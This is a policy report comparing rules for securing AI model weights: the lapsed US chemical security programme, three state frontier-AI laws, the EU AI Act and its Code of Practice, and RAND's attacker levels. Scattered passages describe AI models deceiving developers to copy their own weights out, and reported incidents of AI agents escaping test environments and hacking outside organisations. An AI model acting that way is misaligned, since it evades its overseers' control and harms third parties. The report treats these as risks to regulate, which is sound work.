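Nobody established how much safer the programme had made the country. In 2018 GAO reviewed a new DHS method that compared the scores of security plans before and after the department had worked on them with the companies. GAO objected that the method measured how much security a site had added, not how much less vulnerable it was to attack, and recommended that DHS measure the reduction in vulnerability too. For example, if the chlorine supplier doubled the height of its fence but left the back gate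 unlocked, it would have added security without making itself harder to rob.

An AI regulator would have far fewer plans to review, so it might avoid a backlog this long. But each plan would be harder to judge, and AI developers change their systems much more often than chemical companies change their facilities.

### One senator's objection

CFATS had an end date, unlike the NRC's permanent powers. Congress had moved that date three times since 2014, most recently to 27 July 2023. That summer the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for another two years, Axios reported. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked quick passage in the Senate, which requires that no senator object. The Senate then left for its August recess, and the programme had no legal basis from 28 July. Axios expected Congress to renew it in September.

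Paul made his case in a speech on 26 July, according to *The US government is eager to restore powers to keep dangerous chemicals*, an Associated Press report by Kinnard and Santana published about a month after the lapse. He argued that companies have their own reasons to protect dangerous chemicals and would do so without the law. "My guess is if the program didn't exist, they would still all have fences", he said. He also argued that the rules favoured big businesses, because new companies would struggle to pay for compliance. He objected that the Senate was rushing the bill without asking whether it duplicated other programmes, and offered to drop his objection if the Senate also passed his plan for checking new government programmes for duplication.

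The chemical industry wanted to keep the program, even though it had to pay for the security measures. Matt Fridley of Brenntag, a large chemical distributor, told Kinnard and Santana that inspectors were more interested in finding and fixing problems than in fining people. He said Brenntag would keep its security plans in place, but companies under financial pressure might not. Trade groups were most worried about losing access to the terrorist watchlist. Murray pointed out that companies had been able to plan their security budgets years ahead, and the lapse made that harder.

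This support doesn't refute Paul's claim about big businesses, because if the rules did keep small competitors out, large companies would have had another reason to like them. His claim about self-interest is weaker. A cylinder of chlorine is worth little to its owner compared with the harm it could do in a crowded building, and most of that harm would fall on other people. An owner who thinks only about the investment will therefore spend too little on guarding the cylinder. The inspection results support this, since more than a third of CISA's inspections still found security gaps in 2023, at sites that knew an inspector would come. The severity of those gaps is not public, so the results don't show how many sites a thief could have robbed.

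The same argument applies to AI developers, but they have more to lose from a theft than a chlorine dealer does. A developer whose weights are stolen could lose much of its lead over competitors. Self-interest should therefore lead developers to do more about security than the dealer would, but still less than the public would want if a thief could use the model to hurt people with no connection to the company.

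### Life without the programme

CISA had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month, and these stopped at once. Murray calculated that in the first four months, hundreds of security gaps had gone unnoticed and at least 200 more sites had acquired chemicals that needed better protection. CISA could also no longer track where the chemicals were, because companies no longer had to report them. At the earlier rate, CISA would have carried out about 6,400 more inspections by early December 2026.

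Murray also estimated that companies had given about 36,000 people access to dangerous chemicals in those four months without checking them against the watchlist, and that CISA would probably have found a suspected terrorist among them. This is roughly consistent with the programme's overall rate of 13 matches in 500,000 people, which implies 0.94 expected matches among 36,000 people and about a 60 percent chance of at least one. At the same rates, CISA would have found about nine in the 40 months since the lapse. These estimates are based on very few matches, and Murray was writing to persuade Congress to bring the programme back.

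CISA moved its inspectors to ChemLock, a voluntary programme that gives companies free advice, training and site assessments. Murray called it "in no way a replacement" for CFATS, because the companies that need help most may never ask for it. ChemLock then shrank too. GAO found that CISA had 214 people working on chemical security at the end of September 2024 and 52 a year later, a fall of 76 percent. The main cause was the Trump administration's reduction of the federal workforce in 2025, not the expiry of the law, which had lapsed 14 months before the first count. CISA has since stopped most of its on-site assessments.

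Companies told GAO that they had lost officials who knew their sites well. One said its contact at CISA had brought together police, firefighters and a railway company when an illegal campfire spread to a plant's perimeter fence. After the cuts, the company said, it wouldn't have known whom to call. Representatives also said they had been able to discuss weak points with these officials without fear of punishment. The agency could fine companies, but only after issuing an order, so inspectors had room to give advice first.

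GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have their staff vetted voluntarily, and ask Congress for new powers if it needed them. DHS refused in August 2026, saying that collecting personal details without the old legal framework would raise legal, privacy and cost problems, and that its existing advice to companies was enough. CISA's own officials had told GAO that the lack of vetting posed a significant risk. The privacy problem is real, because an employee whom the government wrongly matches to a terrorist needs a way to clear their name, which CFATS had provided. But DHS could have asked Congress for a narrow law covering only vetting and a way for employees to clear their names, and vetting would cost much less than a corps of inspectors.

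The effects of the lapse are still hard to judge. GAO's 2026 report describes no theft or attack that the programme would have prevented. CISA has not assessed them, and it no longer keeps its old inspection data in a form that GAO could use. The end of CFATS could have tested Paul's prediction that companies would keep up their security when nobody was checking, but no one has gathered the evidence.

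As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have renewed the programme. The rules remain in the Code of Federal Regulations, but CISA has no power to enforce them. If Congress restored that power, the agency would have to hire and train inspectors again and ask thousands of companies for new information, because many of the old plans would be out of date. Rebuilding the programme could therefore take years, even though a single objection was enough to let it lapse. A law on AI weights with an end date would run the same risk, although the end date would also force legislators to review rules that may be outdated.

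### The break-in at the plan store

Companies had filed their Top-Screens, vulnerability assessments and security plans through a government website, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. The rules required anyone who held a copy of these documents to lock it in a safe or similar container when not using it, and to show it only to people who needed to know. After the lapse, CISA took the website offline for companies, but the system still held their files.

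In January 2024, six months after the programme ended, a hacker broke into that system. CISA informed the companies in June, and said the intrusion had lasted from 23 to 26 January and had begun with an Ivanti Connect Secure device, which lets people connect to a network from outside. The hacker installed a web shell, a hidden program that accepts commands over the internet, and used it several times over two days. On 19 January, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect their Ivanti devices because hackers were already exploiting flaws in them.

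CISA warned that the hacker might have had access to Top-Screens, vulnerability assessments, security plans, user accounts, and the personal details that companies had submitted for terrorist vetting. It found no evidence that the hacker had copied any data or got beyond the Ivanti device. It said that the files were encrypted and that the hacker couldn't get the keys. If that is right, the plans probably stayed secret. CISA still asked companies to notify the people they had submitted for vetting. It couldn't do so itself because it had never collected their contact details.

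The files would have been valuable to a thief. A Top-Screen shows what a site holds, and a vulnerability assessment lists its weaknesses, as described by the people who know them best. The government required companies to submit these documents to make their sites safer, and it stored them all in one place. Someone planning to steal chlorine would normally have to watch several sites to find an easy one, but with the whole collection they could compare thousands from a desk.

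There would be far fewer security plans for AI weights than for chemical plants, but each would be more valuable to a thief. The most likely thieves include foreign intelligence services, which already try to break into government networks. They could learn from a plan which employees have access to the weights, how much data can leave the network before an alarm goes off, and which improvements the developer has postponed until next year.

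A regulator could reduce this risk by reading the plans at the developer's offices and taking away only a record of its decision. That would have been impractical for CFATS, which had thousands of plans to review and cleared its backlog by having several specialists work on each one at the same time. With only a handful of developers to cover, a few officials could visit each one. If the regulator needed its own copies, it could keep them on computers not connected to the internet. The law could also require it to destroy the copies if the programme ended, so that it would not have to keep guarding them, as CISA was still doing with the chemical plans six months after it lost the power to use them.

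## California, New York and Illinois: weight security in published frameworks

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to write down how they protect their model weights, publish the document and follow it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act imposes the same duty from 2028.

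Under each law, the document is called a "frontier AI framework" and must cover ten topics, including tests for dangerous abilities, responses to incidents and the security of weights. Chemical companies had to send their security plans to the government and keep them secret, whereas AI developers publish their frameworks on their websites and don't need an official to approve them.

### Who has to publish a framework

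The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers have to count later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The law would therefore cover a model that took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to fine-tune, for a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

Only a "large frontier developer" has to publish a framework, meaning a company that has a covered model and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company with an equally powerful model and revenue of $400 million must publish a short report on each model it releases and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to describe how it protects its weights.

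The revenue limit spares young companies some paperwork, but a thief would get the same model whether the company was above or below the limit. Nuclear rules avoid this problem by basing protection on the material rather than the company's size. The California Legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, which might require more laws. New York and Illinois adopted California's two thresholds.

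### The clause on weights

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. On weights, the framework must describe how the developer uses cybersecurity to stop anyone, inside or outside the company, from changing or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission.

SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased". The word most naturally means weights the developer hasn't published, including those of a closed model that customers use over the internet. But a developer could argue that a model is released when it goes on sale, and that the clause covers only models still in development. On that reading, the developer wouldn't have to describe how it protects the weights behind its main products.

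The clause also sets no minimum level of protection. An official analysis written for the California State Assembly noted that an earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. It can therefore weaken its own security promises without anyone's approval as long as it explains the change, whereas a nuclear licensee would need the NRC's approval first.

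A developer may also redact the published framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Redaction makes sense for weight security because a detailed plan would help a thief. NRC staff read nuclear security plans in full, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to send the unredacted text of their frameworks to any official. Publication is less useful for judging weight security than for judging most of the other topics, because developers have the most reason to remove the details that would show whether the protection is any good.

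### When a developer has to report a theft

None of the three laws makes the theft of weights reportable by itself. Developers in California must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York and Illinois use the same definition.

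Suppose a developer discovers that a thief has copied its model weights. These laws don't require it to tell the state if nobody has been hurt. Months later, someone uses the stolen model to make a poison and injures a neighbour. The theft is now reportable, but the developer may not know that, because it would first have to learn that the poisoner used its model.

The laws also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if they are critical safety incidents. Read literally, the deadline doesn't cover a theft that is likely to lead to deaths until someone has been hurt.

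A theft could still become reportable without an injury if it led to a catastrophe. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped control. A developer would have to report a theft if the stolen model carried out a cyberattack on its own and caused $2 billion of damage, but probably not if the damage came to $900 million and nobody was hurt.

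The reporting rules are stricter when the model itself causes the incident. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. An incident in which a model tricked its developer and copied its own weights to an outside computer could therefore be reportable at once, but an employee copying the same file would not be.

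Legislators may have wanted to avoid overloading the state with reports of minor security breaches. That would justify exempting incidents such as an employee briefly opening the wrong folder, but not the theft of a complete set of weights. No such theft has been publicly confirmed, so a duty to report such thefts would create very little work, and it would give governments time to prepare.

SB 53's whistleblower rules define a critical safety incident more broadly, so a weight theft qualifies if it causes loss of or damage to property. The rules protect employees responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents, so an engineer who guards the weights would probably be protected from retaliation for telling the Attorney General about a broken security promise. The broader definition doesn't widen the company's own duty to report.

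### What New York and Illinois change

The other two laws follow California's closely, but they have shorter reporting deadlines and higher penalties for repeat violations.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft reportable if it causes no harm | No | No | No |
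| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains California's clause on weights but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. A developer that wrote only that it used "industry-standard security" would find that harder to defend in New York than in California.

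New York also has a developer-funded office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can write rules and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It may also consider further reporting requirements, perhaps including thefts that hurt nobody. It is less clear that the office could set a minimum level of security, because the act only requires developers to describe their own practices and follow them.

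Illinois's governor signed its law in early July 2026. The engrossed bill, an earlier stage of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's clause on weights word for word. It requires developers to describe their practices and follow them from January 2028. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* goes further, describing the act as requiring safeguards against theft from January 2027. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a summary of the signed act by the law firm Latham & Watkins, also gives the January 2028 date.

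The main difference in Illinois is a yearly audit, which Latham & Watkins calls the first such requirement in the United States. The developer must hire an outside auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see the unredacted framework, but the developer may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking. These limits avoid creating another store of security plans like the one a hacker broke into at CISA.

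The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework. If a developer promised that two people would approve every copy of the weights and then let employees approve copies alone, the auditor would catch it. But a developer that promised only weak security and provided it would pass, even if a thief could get past it in seconds.

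The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. This arrangement is still better than the contractors' self-assessments at Y-12. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of suitable auditors at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

### Who sets the threat and checks the plan

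The three laws define the catastrophes that developers should help to prevent, but they don't describe the attackers that weight security should stop. Each developer decides for itself whether to protect its weights against amateurs, criminal gangs or foreign intelligence services. The chemical programme also lacked a design-basis threat, but its officials could reject a plan that didn't meet its 18 standards. Under the three state laws, no official can reject a developer's framework for weak security.

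Anthropic's current safeguards leave sophisticated insiders out of scope. SB 53 requires a framework to cover "internal" parties, but it doesn't specify how capable an insider the developer must be able to stop. If Anthropic put the same exclusion in its framework, it could argue that it had described its approach, as the law requires. Disclosing the exclusion would be useful to the public, but the safeguards still wouldn't cover sophisticated insiders.

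California has no routine inspections either. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Attorney General could demand evidence in a lawsuit but would first need a reason to bring one.

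Two newer California laws provide for AI audits without requiring them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors whom developers may choose to hire. A developer that does can cite the audit if someone later sues it over harm caused by its AI, though the audit won't settle the case. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029.

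### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, examines how California should implement SB 53. Its summary describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own protections, because they have much of the expertise, and disclose the reasons for their choices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better laws later.

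The first year has produced little public evidence about weight security. The summary of *Trust but Verify* gives no figures for incidents, violations or penalties. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary of them until 2027. That summary need not include a theft of weights that hurt nobody.

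In the report, Ziosi and the co-authors treat basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" but say California needs a stronger system for assessing models and enough information about serious incidents. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, which the law covers, and another now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports. These links are relevant to the report's case for trusting developers first, though they don't make the report wrong.

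Verification is so far the weaker half of "trust but verify". SB 53 gives officials documents to read and lets the Attorney General sue, but it doesn't set up inspections of a developer's systems.

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended going further by having the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards for AI developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency also called for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The governor's office linked the recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Those incidents differ from people stealing weights, but independent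 testing and wider reporting could help with both.

These are recommendations, and SB 53 remains unchanged until the legislature acts. Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January unless they use a faster route, such as an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. The federal government would also oppose new binding rules.

### Standards that companies set for themselves

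Critics' most serious complaint is that a developer can promise very little and still comply. Suppose one company's framework promises "appropriate access controls", while a rival's promises that two people will approve every copy of its weights. If the rival lets one employee approve a copy alone, it has broken its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The first company never requires a second approval, so its weights may be easier to steal, but the Attorney General would struggle to show that it had broken any promise.

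A lawyer advising either company would therefore have reason to recommend vague wording. The NRC can refuse to approve a vague nuclear plan, but SB 53 makes promises binding without that check, so the risk of a penalty falls mainly on developers that make specific commitments.

The $1 million penalty is small for these companies. It is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a company becomes a large frontier developer, and a company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 53 minutes. A lawsuit could do more damage than the fine, since customers and investors would learn that the company had failed to protect its weights as promised.

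The law's defenders reply that flexibility is the right choice while good practice is still developing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as a framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank the American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The chemical programme's advice about floppy disks became useless, and a 2024 rule that named particular security products might already be useless too.

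SB 53 has also made voluntary promises harder to abandon. Before the law, a company could ignore its published security policy or quietly delete it. A large developer in California now has to follow its framework, explain material changes publicly and avoid materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Competitors, customers and researchers can compare the published promises, which puts some pressure on developers whose frameworks look weak. The redactions make that pressure weaker for weight security than for other topics.

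The need for flexibility is a strong argument against prescriptive rules but a much weaker one against performance-based rules. California could describe the attackers a developer must be able to stop and let the developer choose its defences, much as the chemical programme did with companies. An objection that is harder to answer is that the state would need staff who could judge whether those defences met the standard, and the chemical programme took years to develop that ability.

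California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Moses, it would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes a bill, evidently SB 1047, that would have required cybersecurity protections before training. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 the following year, presenting it as a blueprint for other states. On another occasion, ARI reports, he said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

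## The European Union: a legal duty to secure models and a code that details it

The three state laws require developers to describe how they protect their weights, while the European Union's AI Act requires the protection itself. Article 55(1)(d), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, obliges providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

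Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk of serious and widespread harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so a small company with a very capable model has the same duty as a large one.

The Act doesn't define "adequate". Its recitals explain the articles without adding duties. *Recital 115* mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with technical and physical controls, but it sets no minimum standard for them.

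Lawyers also disagree about when the duty begins. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model (artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. If they are right, Article 55 may not protect a finished model in the months before its launch, when its weights are especially valuable to a thief. Recital 115 supports the opposite reading, since it refers to protection along "the entire model lifecycle". No court appears to have settled the question.

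### The security goal

Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The final text of July 2025, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. That chapter also covers unreleased models, so for companies that sign the code, it fills part of the possible gap before launch.

A provider begins by writing a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside groups that don't work for a government, and any other attackers the provider expects. In setting it, the provider must consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

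The outside group in the code is comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. This group is close to the third of RAND's five attacker classes. The code's insiders include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that copy out their own weights.

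These descriptions set a minimum, so a provider can't plan only for amateurs. But they cover foreign intelligence services only under "other expected threat actors", and the provider decides whether it expects them.

Anthropic has signed the code, yet in August 2026 it described sophisticated insiders as out of scope for its current safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with the code's definition of insider threats, which includes senior managers and industrial spies. Anthropic may mean a narrower group by "sophisticated", and the code allows providers to phase in measures as their models become more capable.

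### Security measures

An appendix to the code lists security objectives and pairs each one with measures for achieving it. They fall into five groups:

- General security covers the company's whole network. The measures include multi-factor login, filters for suspicious email, rules on portable storage devices and regular software updates.
- To protect the weights themselves, the provider keeps a register of every device and location that stores them and sets up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit. Where appropriate, it also uses confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data while the processor is working on it.
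- To harden interfaces, the provider gives access to the weights only to the people and software that need it, and checks this at least every six months. It also reviews the software for flaws and can limit how fast data leaves.
- Against insiders, the provider checks the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or change the weights. It runs models in isolated environments so that they can't copy themselves out, and checks training data for tampering.
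- To test all this, the provider has a team try to break in, pays outsiders who report flaws, and tests the integrity of its staff. It also monitors its networks for intruders.

A limit on outgoing data delays a thief, much as a barrier does at a nuclear site. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in 20 hours through a connection limited to 100 gigabytes an hour, but would need 83 days at one gigabyte an hour. The limit gives monitoring more time to work, but the delay helps only if someone notices the copying before it is finished.

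The testing requirements leave much to the provider's discretion. The provider needs independent security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, and it must run mock break-ins "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". A provider confident in its own staff could read this as permission to test itself.

### Substitutes and exemptions

A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, if its chips don't support confidential computing, it could run the model on machines that have no software able to read their memory. It would have to justify the substitute in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

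Under CFATS, the US chemical programme, officials had to judge each unusual combination of measures from scratch. The code gives providers a default list of measures and requires them to explain any departures, which should make plans quicker to review.

Any list of measures will become outdated. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) partly deals with this in a recital, which recognises that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A provider therefore can't assume that the measures of 2025 will still be enough in 2028.

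The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief could download a better model for free. If open-weight models stay as close behind closed ones as they are now, many closed models could become exempt within about a year of release.

But the code doesn't explain how to decide which model is less capable. A closed model might be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens. When a provider claims that a model is no riskier than an earlier one, the code requires the provider to compare them on both general abilities and the specific danger. The same test would be sensible here. Article 55 itself doesn't contain the exemption, so the AI Office could still ask whether an exempt model's protection was adequate.

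A provider must protect any model that is not exempt until it publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, even if it has already withdrawn the model from sale. The rule also suggests that a closed model remains "unreleased" while customers use it over the internet, whereas California's law is unclear on this.

### What the AI Office receives

The provider sends the AI Office a Model Report, which contains the security goal, all the security measures, an explanation of how they meet the goal, and reasons for any substitute measures. The public gets at most a summary, but the provider may redact the report it sends to the AI Office only where national security law requires. The AI Office therefore sees much more than California officials do.

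The provider must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market, but can start selling without the AI Office's approval. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. The provider must then send an interim report, which doesn't have to describe the security measures. Unlike the NRC, the AI Office may first read about a model's protection months after the weights were created.

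Signatories must also report stolen weights within five days of learning of the theft. Unlike the three state laws, the code doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. It also covers unauthorised access to the weights, even if the intruder copied nothing. The duty is less certain for companies that haven't signed. Article 55 requires all providers of these models to report "serious incidents" but doesn't mention theft, so a company could argue that a theft isn't serious until someone misuses the model.

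### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would hurt a careless provider, but it would not retrieve a copy of the model that had already been stolen.

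Fines for inadequate security can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That might be enough to read a few security reports closely, but those staff also have to assess what the models can do.

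The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, many of them about copyright, and providers of models with systemic risk also got questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the security questions were mainly about how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October she named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies among the recipients. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

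The same month, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. It added that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. Nobody stole weights in these incidents, but a test environment that fails to contain an agent might also fail to stop a model from copying its own weights out.

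As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have fined a provider over security, ordered one to improve its security, or published what it learned from the answers. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) found legal experts who question how far the office's powers extend.

### Signatories and everyone else

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers weights. Meta refused, saying "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

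According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign the code must still obey the Act and show by other means that they comply. They don't have to write a security goal or use the code's list of measures. But the AI Office will probably compare their security with the code anyway, since it has no other equally detailed standard.

Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a provider complies with the Act. A signatory that breaks a promise can be fined only if it has also broken the Act, which would depend on whether its remaining protection was adequate. In California, by contrast, a broken promise is itself a violation. European providers therefore have less reason to keep their promises vague, and a vague promise doesn't protect them if their security is poor.

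### Who should name the attacker

CFATS and the code both let companies choose their own security measures, and neither has a full design-basis threat. Under CFATS, chemical companies described possible attackers in their vulnerability assessments, but DHS decided how dangerous each site was, supplied scenarios and could reject a weak plan. An AI provider decides which attackers to plan for beyond the code's minimum, and no official has to approve that choice before the model goes on sale.

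At the lower end, the code is more precise than the chemical rules were. An AI Office official can at least ask whether ten professionals with €1 million could get the weights, while chemical inspectors had no such benchmark. But because the code's figures are public, an attacker with €5 million knows that some providers may not have planned for an attack with that budget. The NRC keeps its own figures secret for that reason.

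Two good arguments support letting providers set the goal above that floor. A provider is the first to know what its new model can do, so it can plan for a stronger attacker as soon as a test reveals a dangerous ability, without waiting for a regulator to revise a design-basis threat. The AI Office can also compare providers' goals and, if one company plans for government hackers, ask why a rival with an equally capable model does not.

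The main problem with the code is that it gives providers a reason to leave the attackers who worry governments most out of their security goals. A provider has to meet the goal it sets, so if it names a foreign intelligence service, it must show the AI Office how its measures would stop one. OpenAI and Anthropic probably can't do that yet, judging by the assessments reported in December 2026. A company that leaves government hackers out of its goal has a much easier report to write.

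Providers also lack governments' classified intelligence about those attackers. GAO worried that the nuclear industry appeared to have influenced the NRC's design-basis threat, but under the code AI providers write most of the threat description themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that the Act as a whole gives providers so much discretion that it could dilute the limits on AI agents.

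Speed and inside knowledge are good reasons to let a provider plan for more than the minimum, but not to set the same minimum for every model, however dangerous. The Commission could keep the security goal but require providers of the most capable models to cover government hackers in it. Until then, the AI Office could object that a weak goal doesn't provide the "adequate" protection required by Article 55. The provider could reply that it had met the only attacker description the EU has published, and a court might have to decide.

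## Attacker levels for AI weights and whether they can serve as a design-basis threat

The European code describes one outside attacker, a team of ten professionals, and lets each provider decide whether to plan for anyone stronger. A government that wanted to define stronger attackers itself would probably start from RAND's 2024 study, which gave companies and officials a common scale for attackers. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and searched the public record for evidence of each kind of attack.

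### From 38 kinds of attack to five levels

RAND lists 38 methods that could help a thief reach a model's weights. Some need only a computer, such as guessing passwords or exploiting a flaw in software that the company hasn't updated. Others involve bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, tampering with a supplier's product or breaking in with guns. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, more than two years after a fix came out.

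The researchers sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. They then scored how likely a single operation from each class was to succeed with each attack method against an average technology company. Eight methods were probably beyond the three weaker classes but within reach of the stronger ones. A company preparing for foreign intelligence services therefore has to consider eight methods that it could ignore if it were preparing only for criminals.

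Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed to stop attackers at the same-numbered level. It includes all the measures from the security levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
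| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, an interface that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network |

At SL3, employees can work with the weights only through restricted software. A thief has to get through two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An SL5 company supervises everyone who goes near the stored weights. It also develops its own hardware and software or buys them from an extremely reliable supplier.

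In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A company would need new devices that could run an isolated model for online customers without exposing its weights.

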